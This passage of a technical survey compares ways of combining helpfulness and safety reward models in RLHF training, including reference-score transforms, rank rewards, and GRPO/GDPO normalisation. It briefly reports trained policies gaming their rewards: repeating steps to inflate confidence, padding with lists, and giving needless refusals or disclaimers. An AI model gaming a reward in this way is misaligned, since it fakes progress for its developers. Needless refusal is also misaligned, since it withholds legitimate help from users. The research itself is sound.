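In the running example, response A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and response B scores 2 for both. With a helpfulness reference of 2 and a safety reference of 1, they tie. Lowering the safety reference to 0 favours A by 1.2 to 1, because both responses then comfortably pass on safety. Raising the safety reference to 4 favours B by 1.7 to 1.

Choosing references therefore still amounts to choosing weights. Wang and colleagues used the weighted sum as a guide when choosing theirs. Equal weights had worked best for best-of-n sampling, so they made the references comparable there. In reinforcement learning, a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference. But people can discuss whether a response should be more helpful than three quarters of what the base policy writes, whereas a weight of 0.6 can't be interpreted without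 knowing the units of both scores. A percentile also doesn't change with the unit, so if a retrained model gives scores a sixth larger, a response at the median stays at the median.

### How well it works

Wang and colleagues trained a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with 220 million parameters each, and used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They evaluated the resulting policies with a much larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. When they trained for each quality separately, the transformed reward produced better policies than the raw score at every distance from the base policy. Evaluation with a prompted PaLM 2 model also favored the transformed reward. Policies trained with it relied less on shortcuts. With raw scores, the policy trained for helpfulness wrote many lists, and the responses of the one trained for harmlessness repeatedly recommended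 consulting a therapist or a lawyer.

In the combined experiments, a response won if it beat the base policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums, both in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses and in reinforcement learning. The gap was largest where the policy had moved furthest from the base policy, where the weighted sum suffered from over-optimisation. Closer to the base policy there was little over-optimisation, so Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement there to the requirement that a response be good on both qualities.

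That explanation is plausible, but the test favours their method. The best-of-n version of the rule maximises the estimated probability of beating both medians, which is almost exactly how the judge defined a win, while a weighted sum maximises a different quantity. The experiment shows that the transformed sum produces balanced responses, but the developer still has to decide whether balance is the goal.

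An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since the reference is constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction, which amounts to using zero as the reference for every prompt, made the policy worse than training on raw scores. If zero is far above the scores of all the responses to a prompt, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line and has almost no effect. If zero is far below them, the reward is nearly flat and the policy learns almost nothing. The result suggests that arbitrary zeros harm training in practice, but we can't tell from it how much the offsets varied between prompts, because a zero that was equally badly placed for all of them could have had the same effect.

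A later test of the transformation was less favourable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of reshaping a single reward model's score, using a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They propose their own method, PAR, which also subtracts a reference score but applies the sigmoid without the logarithm:

reward = average over reference responses of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

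The table shows the trained policies' length-corrected win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, and their scores on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid of the centred score (PAR) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

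The log-sigmoid prevented the collapse that training on the raw score caused, but the policy was no better than the starting model on AlpacaEval. During training, its reward kept rising while its win rate fell. Fu and colleagues argue that a reward should be bounded so that extreme values don't destabilise the part of the algorithm that predicts future rewards. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound of zero but no lower bound. Fu and colleagues also found that centred versions of several curves consistently beat uncentred ones, which agrees with the ablation. A single reference response was enough for PAR.

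PAR's advantage may not carry over to a sum of helpfulness and safety, which Fu and colleagues did not test. Suppose one response is certain to beat its reference on helpfulness and certain to lose on safety, while another has an even chance on each. The two sigmoids add up to 1 for both responses. The log-sigmoid separates them, since the probability of being good on both qualities is 0 for the first and 25% for the second. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, which causes trouble in training but also stops helpfulness from making up for severe harm.

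### A threshold found by trial and error

Developers can also apply a nonlinear function to the rewards without choosing a reference response. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) bases this function on the Inada conditions in economics. Under these conditions, an extra loaf of bread is worth a great deal to someone who has none and almost nothing to someone who has plenty.

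The transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor p for scores below it, and a number γ that controls how quickly gains above it lose value. With γ = 0, gains keep their full value, and with γ = 1, they count logarithmically. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried 24 combinations, including the one that leaves the score unchanged, and chose p = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, which gives

log(1 + r) if r > 0, and 2r if r ≤ 0.

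They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. The comparison policy, trained on the sum of the two raw scores, had learned some strange habits. For example, when asked about hot dog toppings, it wished the user a great day and said it was not a doctor. A larger Gemma model judged the policy trained with the transformed score more harmless in 75% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and more helpful in 52%. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the policy's win rate is 61% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness.

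The threshold is a single number on the harmlessness model's scale. The paper describes training this model on comparisons and mentions no centring step, so its zero is arbitrary. Because the formula uses only r − τ, adding 1 to every harmlessness score has the same effect as lowering τ by 1. The search over thresholds therefore also shows the effect of adding a constant to every harmlessness score. The table gives win rates on the validation data with p = 2 and γ = 1, leaving out ties.

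| Threshold τ | Same as keeping τ = 0 and | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Adding 10 to every score | 64% | 55% |
| −1 | Adding 1 to every score | 50% | 65% |
| 0 | No change | 77% | 51% |
| 5 | Subtracting 5 from every score | 63% | 9% |

An offset of one point removes the whole advantage in harmlessness, even though it would not change any prediction about the comparisons. An offset of −5 ruins helpfulness. A developer who used a new harmlessness model would have to search for τ again.

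Some results also differ from what the theory predicts. With γ = 1 and τ = 0, raising the penalty factor from 1 to 2 to 3 should make the policy more careful, but its harmlessness win rate fell from 89% to 77% to 59%. With a factor of 1, the policy avoided answering questions and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons. Variation between training runs may explain part of this pattern. The chosen settings had an average win rate of 64%, but several others reached 61% to 63%, so the evidence for those settings is weak.

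Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a threshold tuned in this way as more principled and scalable than one that depends on the prompt. It also takes less work, since it needs no reference responses. But if the offset in the scores varies by prompt, only a threshold that also varies by prompt can adjust for it. A developer could easily combine the two ideas by subtracting the score of a refusal before applying the threshold, so that τ = 0 would mean "as harmless as a refusal" on every prompt. The scale of the scores would still matter, since doubling them has the same effect below the threshold as doubling p.

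### Ranks instead of scores

Replacing each score with a rank removes the scale as well as the offset. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) samples many responses to a prompt from the base policy and defines a response's calibrated reward as the share of them that it outscores, with ties counting half. Although this value is called calibrated, it is not a probability that the response is correct or safe.

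Changing the scores does not affect the ranks as long as the order is preserved. This holds for an offset, a new unit or a nonlinear transformation, even if the change differs from prompt to prompt. If ties are negligible, the ranks of the base policy's own responses are also spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for ten prompts and found that the relation varied considerably, so a rank carries different information from a raw score.

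Estimating a rank requires a lot of samples. With K samples, the error for every possible response is at most

√(log(2/δ) / 2K)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 samples per prompt, which guarantees an error below 0.14 with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take over 18,000. Typical errors are smaller than these limits, and the samples can be drawn once before training starts.

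Because ranks always have the same distribution, a developer can design a reward curve once and reuse it with other models. For harmlessness, Balashankar and colleagues designed a curve for an attacker who asks the same question several times and keeps the worst answer. They rewarded a response of rank q with −e^(−10q). The reward rises by 0.63 from the very bottom to the 10th percentile, but by less than 0.01 from the median to the top. Against this attacker, the method raised the win rate by up to 5% over the best alternative. With other curves, it improved best-of-n results by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries.

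Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use ranks to solve a problem that resembles the unknown offset. The optimal policy's normalising constant Z(x), which is the average of exp(score/β) over the base policy's responses, is extremely hard to estimate from samples. For normally distributed scores and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ of them. Methods such as DPO train on pairs of responses so that Z(x) cancels. With ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is a simple integral,

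Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1),

and it is the same for every prompt. The method, QRPO, can therefore train on single responses, by fitting β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) to the response's rank minus β log Z. With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so at the start of training the policy becomes more likely to produce a response only if it ranks above the 77th percentile.

On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO. In chat, QRPO did clearly better than DPO with the Llama model and about as well as the strongest alternatives with a Mistral model. Matrenok and colleagues needed only one to three reference responses per prompt for their best chat models. With one reference response, the rank shows only whether the model's response matched or beat the reference, so even very coarse ranks can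 be useful.

Both papers train for one quality at a time, so neither tests a sum of a helpfulness rank and a safety rank. The offsets and units of the two reward models would not affect such a sum. But the sum would also leave out how large the differences between responses are and whether any response is acceptable, and safety depends on both.

Suppose 64 responses to a prompt about explosives have safety scores spread evenly from 3 to 6 points below the score of a refusal, so all of them are harmful. Another 64 responses, to a prompt about baking, all score within 0.1 points of a refusal, so all of them are safe. The table compares the best and worst response to each prompt under three measures of safety.

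| Response | Score relative to a refusal | Rank | Chance of beating the median response | Chance of beating a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, least harmful | −3 | 100% | 82% | 5% |
| Explosives, most harmful | −6 | 0% | 18% | 0.2% |
| Baking, safest | 0.1 | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Baking, least safe | −0.1 | 0% | 48% | 48% |

The least harmful instructions for making explosives get the highest possible safety rank, the same as the safest baking answer. Within the baking prompt, a trivial difference in safety can move an answer from 0% to 100%. If a baking answer is at the 90th percentile for helpfulness and the 20th for safety, its ranks add up to 1.1. That is lower than the 1.2 for an answer at the 60th percentile for both, although their safety scores differ by only 0.08 points.

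Comparing each response with the median solves the baking problem but not the explosives problem. The transformed safety score still depends on the size of the difference, so the gap of 0.08 points changes it by only 0.04. But the least harmful explosives answer has an 82% chance of counting as good. Wang and colleagues used the median as their harmlessness reference in best-of-n sampling, and the prompts in their combined reinforcement learning all came from the helpfulness data, where most responses were probably harmless. On prompts written to provoke harmful answers, about half of the base policy's responses would count as good under the same reference. Of the three measures, only the comparison with a refusal shows that all the explosives answers are unacceptable.

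Ranks also lose information as training succeeds. Once a policy's responses beat every sample from the base policy, they all have a rank of 1 and get the same reward. Matrenok and colleagues suggest periodically replacing the base policy with the improved one and ranking against new samples. This is reasonable for helpfulness, since the policy has to beat better responses each round. But it also makes the safety standard depend on the current policy. If one round of training makes the policy more harmful on some type of prompt, the next round will rank its responses against a more harmful set.

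## Does normalising each score by its own statistics make the weights meaningful?

Like ranking, standardising removes the unit of a score, but it keeps some information about how far apart two responses are. The developer subtracts the mean of a set of scores and divides by their standard deviation, so that a score of 1 means "one standard deviation above average" for every reward model. If helpfulness then has a weight of 1 and safety a weight of 0.5, safety appears to count half as much. Whether safety actually counts half as much depends on which responses the developer uses to calculate the mean and standard deviation.

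### What happens when developers add first

Most of this work builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares them with each other. With several rewards, developers usually add them up and then calculate each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely:

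A = (r_sum − group mean of r_sum) / (group standard deviation of r_sum).

Subtracting the group mean removes all per-prompt offsets. But dividing by the group's standard deviation, like the whitening in Llama 2, happens after developers have combined the scores, so it can't correct an imbalance between them. If helpfulness scores vary by about 2 points within a group and safety scores by about 0.1, the advantage reflects nearly only helpfulness.

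Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured such an imbalance in *Two is better than one*, where they trained small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems without an answer key. One reward was the share of sampled responses that reached the same final answer, which lies between 0 and 1. The other was "self-certainty", a measure of the model's confidence in its own tokens, which has a much larger range. When they added the two with equal weights and then normalised the sum, the training gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement. When they normalised each reward first, the gradients were of similar size. After 280 training steps, the model solved 67.2% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with separate normalisation and 46.5% without it.

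The imbalance did so much damage because a model can easily raise its confidence without getting better at solving problems. A model trained on self-certainty alone learned to write that it would work step by step and then repeat its first step until it reached its output limit. By step 240, it solved no GSM8K problems.

So equal weights on raw scores can have very unequal effects. The experiment is weaker evidence for normalising within every group, because multiplying the agreement score by one fixed number between 10 and 20 would also have corrected the average imbalance.

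### Normalising within the group

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published a method in January that normalises each reward separately among the responses to one prompt. For reward k and response j,

A_k(j) = (r_k(j) − group mean of r_k) / (group standard deviation of r_k).

The method then adds the results with weights,

A(j) = w₁A₁(j) + … + w_nA_n(j),

and standardises these totals over the whole batch of prompts. The last step keeps the training signal at a stable size when developers add more rewards, and it doesn't affect the balance between them.

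Liu and colleagues mainly argue that GRPO loses information. Suppose a system samples responses in groups of two and gives each response one point if it is correct and one if it follows the required format. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, although the better response in the second group met two requirements instead of one. GDPO gives the second group −1.41 and 1.41.

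Another of Liu and colleagues' examples does not work as described. Three responses have correctness rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and format rewards of 0, 0 and 1. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero, and Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero ones. But the normalised correctness rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the normalised format rewards are the negatives of these. With equal weights they cancel, so GDPO's advantages are also zero. This happens whenever two equally weighted rewards have a constant sum within the group.

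The experiments nevertheless favour GDPO in most cases. The table shows results for tool calling and AIME. In tool calling, a model has to request the right software function in the right format, and the results are averages over five training runs. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and the model had to stay within 4,000 tokens.

| Task and starting model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
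| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten cases, GRPO in four (by less than one point each), and they tied in one. With three rewards for writing code, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO but produced fewer bugs and overlong responses.

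In the tool-calling task with the smaller model, GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached an accuracy of 29.3%, but none of its outputs had the correct format. The reward ranges may explain this. Correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so a difference in format produced only a small advantage. Ordinary GRPO amplifies that difference in groups where all responses are equally correct.

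Nearly all the rewards in these experiments were fixed rules that returned one of a few values, often just 0 or 1. GDPO erases the size of the gaps between scores, which matters much more with a learned reward model, because its scores are continuous.

### Frozen statistics and a shared scale

Another option is to calculate the mean and standard deviation once, before reinforcement learning begins. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, did this in February for a medical question-answering system at Alibaba. It combines many kinds of reward, including 0-or-1 checks and the unbounded scores of reward models trained on comparisons. The team sampled responses from the starting policy on a validation set and used them to estimate a mean μ_k and a standard deviation σ_k for each reward. Every later score becomes

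r̃_k = clip((r_k − μ_k)/σ_k, −5, 5),

where the clipping limits extreme values. Xu and colleagues freeze the statistics because the policy changes quickly at the start of training, and statistics that follow it would keep changing the objective.

Apart from the clipping, this is a weighted sum with fixed weights w_k/σ_k. The ranking of two responses therefore doesn't depend on the rest of their group, and one point of safety counts equally on every prompt. Xu and colleagues combined the normalisation with a new weighting scheme, so their results don't show how much the normalisation helped by itself.

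However, dividing by σ_k can bring the unknown offsets back into a rule that doesn't otherwise depend on them. The variance of a model's scores over many prompts is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' means, and those means include the per-prompt offsets. Suppose a safety model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' means have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2, so one original point counts as 0.32 after normalising. If a retrained model makes the same predictions for every comparison but its prompt means have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is about 1.4, and one point counts as 0.71. Safety's influence has more than doubled, although the two models can't be distinguished by comparisons. The developer can avoid this by sampling several responses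 per prompt and pooling only the variances within prompts.

In September, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, combined frozen calibration with a shared scale. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward and cost models in the style of Safe RLHF. They first calibrated both scores with fixed statistics from 512 prompts, then subtracted each group's mean to get B₁ and B₂. Finally, they divided both by the same number:

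A_i = (B_i − mean of B_i) / (standard deviation of B₁ + B₂),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the tokens of the responses. Because the denominator is shared, A₁ + A₂ ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as the sum of their calibrated scores does. A group in which safety barely varies gets a weak safety signal. If the calibration uses overall standard deviations, though, the offsets can still affect it in the way described above.

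ORPG does more than add the two advantages. It calculates a separate gradient for each reward. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, it reduces the dominance of the larger one. For example, if one gradient is 9 times as long as the other and their cosine similarity is 0.8, the default settings lower the ratio of their contributions to about 6.7. When the gradients conflict, ORPG removes the part of each that opposes the other. The table gives average scores over three test sets.

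| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| ORPG with the gradients simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Full ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The third row is the fairest test of the shared scale against GDPO. Helpfulness is nearly equal, while harmlessness is 0.26 higher, about three times the standard deviation between ORPG's runs. The scale may not be the only reason, since ORPG also clips the updates for the two rewards separately. Most of the remaining gain came from reducing the dominance of the larger gradient. Some of the improvement could be over-optimisation, because Fang and colleagues name only one pair of scoring models for both training and evaluation, and this experiment had no KL penalty.

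### The weight changes from prompt to prompt

When the developer divides a score by its group's standard deviation σ_k(x), one point of the original score has an effective weight of w_k/σ_k(x). If safety scores have a standard deviation of 2 across responses to a question about explosives and 0.02 across responses to a question about baking, one point of the original safety score counts 100 times as much for the baking question as for the explosives question.

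The effect is easiest to see in a group of two. Response A has a helpfulness score of 3 and a safety score of 0.00, and response B scores 1 and 0.02. Standardising two different scores always gives 0.71 to the higher one and −0.71 to the lower one. A therefore gets 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for safety, B gets the reverse, and both total zero. The safety difference might be noise, yet it cancels a helpfulness advantage of two points. If B's safety score were 20 instead of 0.02, the responses would still tie. On the original scale, A wins by 1.98 points in the first case and B wins by 18 in the second, and any scale shared by both scores would give the same winners.

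Larger groups preserve more of the gaps, but with G responses, no standardised score can be further from zero than (G − 1)/√G. Liu and colleagues used groups of 4 for tool calling and 16 for mathematics, which gives limits of 1.5 and 3.75. In a group of four with one harmful response and three equally safe ones, the harmful response gets −1.5 for safety, whether it is slightly rude or explains how to make a nerve agent. With continuous scores, GDPO therefore treats a gap of one point like a gap of two within each reward, which is what Liu and colleagues criticise GRPO for doing.

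When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation can be useful because each violation counts more as violations become rarer. If 8 of 16 responses break a rule, the normalised gap between compliance and violation is 1.9. If only one does, the gap is 4. Many developers would want this behaviour for a safety rule.

Normalisation may also help explain why changing the weights sometimes has little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight for correct mathematics answers at 1 and lowered the weight for staying within the length limit. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to a short answer being much easier to produce than a correct one, so the model learns the length limit first whatever its weight. If normalisation also makes violations count more as they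 become rare, it partly offsets the lower weight.

The solution was to award the length point only to correct answers. With GDPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight then had a much more predictable effect. This condition works because "correct" has a clear meaning. A developer who wanted to award helpfulness points only to responses that pass a learned safety threshold would again need a zero point for safety.

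### An objection to separate normalisation

*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report by Alibaba's MAI team on software agents that plan tasks on mobile phones, objects to GDPO directly. Dividing each component by its own spread changes its effective weight, so the normalised sum can rank two responses differently from the original combined reward, as in the tie between A and B.

The objection is part of a wider argument about small weights. Let a response earn 1 for success and lose λe for its cost, where e measures the tokens and tools that it used. If every response in a group succeeds, the reward varies only because of cost, so its standard deviation is λσ_e. GRPO's advantage is then

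−λ(e − mean of e) / (λσ_e) = −(e − mean of e) / σ_e.

The weight λ has cancelled out. A developer may have set it to 0.1 to make cost a minor concern, but in groups where every attempt succeeds, differences in cost produce advantages as large as the difference between success and failure does in other groups.

The MAI team's remedy is to stop the denominator from falling below √(p(1 − p)) in groups with a success rate above a threshold p. This minimum is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward with success rate p. The table shows the typical size of the advantage in a fully successful group when λ is 0.1, using an illustrative p of 0.9, which gives a minimum of 0.3. The GDPO figures are from before it standardises over the batch.

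| Method | Cost varies by 0.2 | Cost varies by 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| GDPO | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Minimum denominator | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

GDPO applies the weight of 0.1 after the division, so it avoids GRPO's flaw of cancelling the weight. But it gives a negligible variation in cost the same influence as a substantial one, whereas setting a minimum denominator preserves the difference.

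In the team's experiments, the full training method was about as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning and used 32.5% fewer output tokens. Without the minimum denominator, responses became even shorter, but accuracy levelled off lower. This supports the diagnosis of GRPO. The comparison did not include GDPO, so it can't settle the objection to separate normalisation.

Fang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from mathematics, where they rewarded correct answers and responses under 4,000 tokens. GDPO reduced average length from 3,165 to 1,392 tokens, but accuracy fell from 65.5% to 59.4%. GRPO's accuracy also fell, to 60.7%, so the problem was not specific to GDPO. ORPG reached 66.0% with about 2,400 tokens, even without its special treatment of gradients. It didn't divide the length signal by its spread, but it also compared lengths only among correct responses, which may have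 mattered more.

Joarder and colleagues take the opposite view, although not in response to *Qwen-Planner-Agent*. They argue that adding raw scores introduces a hidden weight, the ratio of the scores' standard deviations, and that normalising each score separately removes it, so that the written weights control the mix "as intended". The disagreement is partly about what the developer intended. The MAI team designed its reward by hand, with 1 for success and a chosen penalty for cost, so its units are meaningful and its ranking is worth preserving. That reason doesn't apply to the raw sum of two reward models, because their units came from how consistently annotators chose.

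That makes the objection weaker for learned scores, but it doesn't justify a different correction for every prompt. Each reward model has only one unit, so a single factor corrects it for all prompts. Dividing by each group's spread also removes real differences between prompts, such as whether safety is at stake.

### A third response can reverse the order

When scores are normalised within a group, the ranking of two responses can also depend on the other responses in the group. Suppose A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and B scores 0 and 1. A has the higher raw sum, 2 to 1. The table shows their totals after each score is normalised separately, for two groups that differ only in the third response.

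| Third response (helpfulness, safety) | A's total | B's total | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | −0.96 | 0.40 | B |
| (2, 10) | −0.09 | −1.64 | A |

With the third response at (10, 0), the helpfulness scores spread out, which shrinks A's two-point lead to 0.38, while B's one-point safety lead grows to 1.73. With the third response at (2, 10), the safety scores spread out, and B's safety lead shrinks to 0.18. An extremely harmful third response, at (2, −10), has nearly the same effect as an extremely safe one. It makes the safety difference between A and B nearly irrelevant, so training favours A.

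In practice, the policy keeps sampling new groups, so the order of A and B may change from one group to the next. Over many groups the effects average out, but the average depends on what else the policy tends to write. As training changes the policy, it also changes how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety.

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, explains why this is hard to avoid. Its results carry over if reward models take the place of people and responses take the place of options. Amartya Sen (1970), in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, extended Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to utilities that have sizes as well as an order. He considered rules that turn the utilities of two or more people, finite in number, into a complete and consistent ranking of at least three options, and examined four conditions:

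- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking for every possible set of utilities.
- Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, the ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always determine the ranking.

No rule satisfies all four conditions if each person's utility has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and changing them must not change the ranking. The reason is similar to the one in the tie example. Independence lets the rule use only the scores of A and B to rank them. If each model's zero and unit are arbitrary, a safety gap of 0.02 can be rewritten as a gap of 20, so the rule has to treat the two gaps alike. That leaves only which response each model prefers, and Arrow had already shown that preferences alone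 are not enough to satisfy all four conditions.

Normalising within the group avoids the impossibility result by giving up independence, so the ranking of A and B can depend on the other responses in the group. A weighted sum of raw scores keeps independence, but its ranking depends on the scores' units. With frozen statistics, the ranking of A and B depends on the responses in the calibration set, but these stay the same throughout training and the developer can inspect them.

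A reward model's unit is unknown but constant across prompts, so Sen's result doesn't force developers to choose a new unit for each prompt. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) examined a case closer to this one. They allowed each person's utility to have its own zero but required a shared unit, so that rescaling one person's utilities meant rescaling everyone's by the same factor. They kept unrestricted domain and independence, and strengthened Pareto so that an option also ranks higher if it is better for one person and worse for nobody. They also required anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who has which utilities. The only rule that satisfies these conditions ranks options by the sum of utilities.

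This agrees with the earlier calculation that only weighted sums are unaffected by offsets. But the theorem assumes a common unit and gives no way to find it. Anonymity is also a strange requirement for helpfulness and safety, which aren't interchangeable the way two citizens are. Without anonymity, a sum with any positive weights meets the other conditions, so the theorem doesn't determine how much weight safety should get.

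### Equal influence and the right weight

In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord make the best-developed philosophical case for dividing by the standard deviation. They discuss people whose utilities have no common unit, and a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and can't compare the values the theories assign. They propose giving every person or theory "equal say", and argue that equal variance is the most plausible way to do this. They prove that equalising variance has desirable properties that other statistical methods lack, but also show that different assumptions would lead to other methods.

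A short calculation shows what equal influence means for a policy. Suppose training slightly increases the probability of responses with a high weighted sum, multiplying each probability by a factor proportional to exp(ε Σ w_j r_j) for a small ε. The average of score k then rises by about

ε Σ_j w_j Cov(r_k, r_j).

If the scores are uncorrelated, this rise equals εw_kσ_k², or εw_kσ_k when measured in the score's own standard deviations. With equal weights, a score with a standard deviation of 5 therefore rises five times as much, measured this way, as a score with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each score by σ_k makes the rises equal. Correlated scores complicate this, since two copies of the same helpfulness model would together give helpfulness twice the weight of safety.

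Equal influence is a reasonable starting point for people, who have a claim to equal consideration, or for theories nobody can decide between, but a reward model has no such claim. Its standard deviation measures how much the sampled responses differ on its scale, not how much the difference matters. If a developer calibrates on baking questions, where safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, each point of safety counts 30 times as much as if the developer calibrates on prompts about weapons, where safety matters more but the standard deviation is 3.

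Xu and colleagues' medical system provides a warning about enforcing equality during training. One of their schemes adjusted the weights λ_k so that every reward contributed an equal share of the total, defining the share as

λ_k r̄_k / Σ_j λ_j r̄_j,

where r̄_k is the batch average of reward k. The weights and scores oscillated, and between steps 200 and 400 the model's use of an image-search tool collapsed. Xu and colleagues explain that easy skills such as formatting improved first, so the scheme cut their weights and increased those of harder skills, which the model could not yet learn. Formatting then deteriorated, and the cycle began again.

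The definition of a share may have contributed, because it uses each reward's average rather than its spread. Equal shares are therefore different from equal variances, and they bring back the dependence on zero points, since adding a constant to a score changes its supposed contribution. If the averages use the normalised scores, as the order of the steps implies, they all start near zero, and the formula divides one near-zero number by another.

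The alternative scheme deliberately used unequal weights. It raised a reward's weight when performance was far below a target or when the estimated probability of acceptable answers was below 50%, and lowered it when the reward duplicated others. Senior physicians compared responses to 100 difficult cases and found 9 severe errors with this scheme and 21 with equal contributions. The comparison tested several changes together, so the weights may not account for the whole difference. The 50% rule also requires scores with a meaningful zero.

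ORPG's results point partly in the other direction, since reducing the dominance of the larger gradient improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. That adjustment was modest and kept some of the original difference in size. Both experiments suggest that normalisation helps prevent one score from dominating by accident. But to decide how much influence safety should have, developers need information from outside the scores, such as people's overall judgements of responses that differ in both helpfulness and harmlessness.

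## What can labelled examples fix that preference comparisons cannot?

Developers can't tell from the scores alone where unsafe responses begin on the safety model's scale, or how much helpfulness should make up for a lost point of safety. Labels on single responses can show where unsafe responses begin, which preference comparisons can't do because they don't reveal whether either response is acceptable. Since these labels contain nothing about helpfulness, developers can work out how to weigh it against safety from overall judgements of pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer.

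### From a score to a probability

Suppose a developer has trained a safety model on comparisons, and annotators have labelled a few hundred responses as safe or unsafe. The developer can then fit

P(unsafe) = σ(αs + β),

where s is the safety score. This is logistic regression with one variable. The slope α comes out negative, because safer responses score higher, and annotators are evenly split at s = −β/α. With α = −1.5 and β = 3, that border is at 2, and a response with a score of 4 has a 5% chance of being unsafe.

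Fitting α and β to labelled examples corrects for any scale and for any offset that all prompts share. If a retrained model gives a score of 2s + 10 where the old model gave s, refitting gives α = −0.75 and β = 10.5, and every response keeps its old probability.

Fitting a single curve to the labelled examples does not remove offsets that differ between prompts. Suppose the border between safe and unsafe is at a score of 3 on half of the prompts and at −3 on the other half, and each extra point lowers the log-odds of being unsafe by one. A response with a score of 0 then has a 95% chance of being unsafe on the first half of the prompts and a 5% chance on the other. A single curve can only give the average, 50%, which is wrong for both. At a score of 1 the average is 45%, so an extra point seems to make little difference, although it changes the odds by a factor of 2.7 on every prompt. An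 unexpectedly shallow slope can therefore be a sign of per-prompt offsets, but an inaccurate safety model would also produce one.

The developer can remove the offset by subtracting the score of a refusal to the same prompt before fitting. Then β reflects how far below a refusal a response can score before most annotators call it unsafe. Developers can also use the labels while training the safety model, as Meta may have done with Llama 2's auxiliary loss and as Safe RLHF does with its classification terms. The boundary between safe and unsafe can then vary with the prompt, but learning it for many kinds of prompt takes far more labels than fitting two numbers.

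The labelled responses also need to resemble the ones the policy writes. If half of the labelled responses are unsafe but only 1% of the policy's are, β is too high by log 99, or 4.6, assuming that the two sets differ only in this proportion. A response with a fitted probability of 50% of being unsafe then has a true probability of 1%.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

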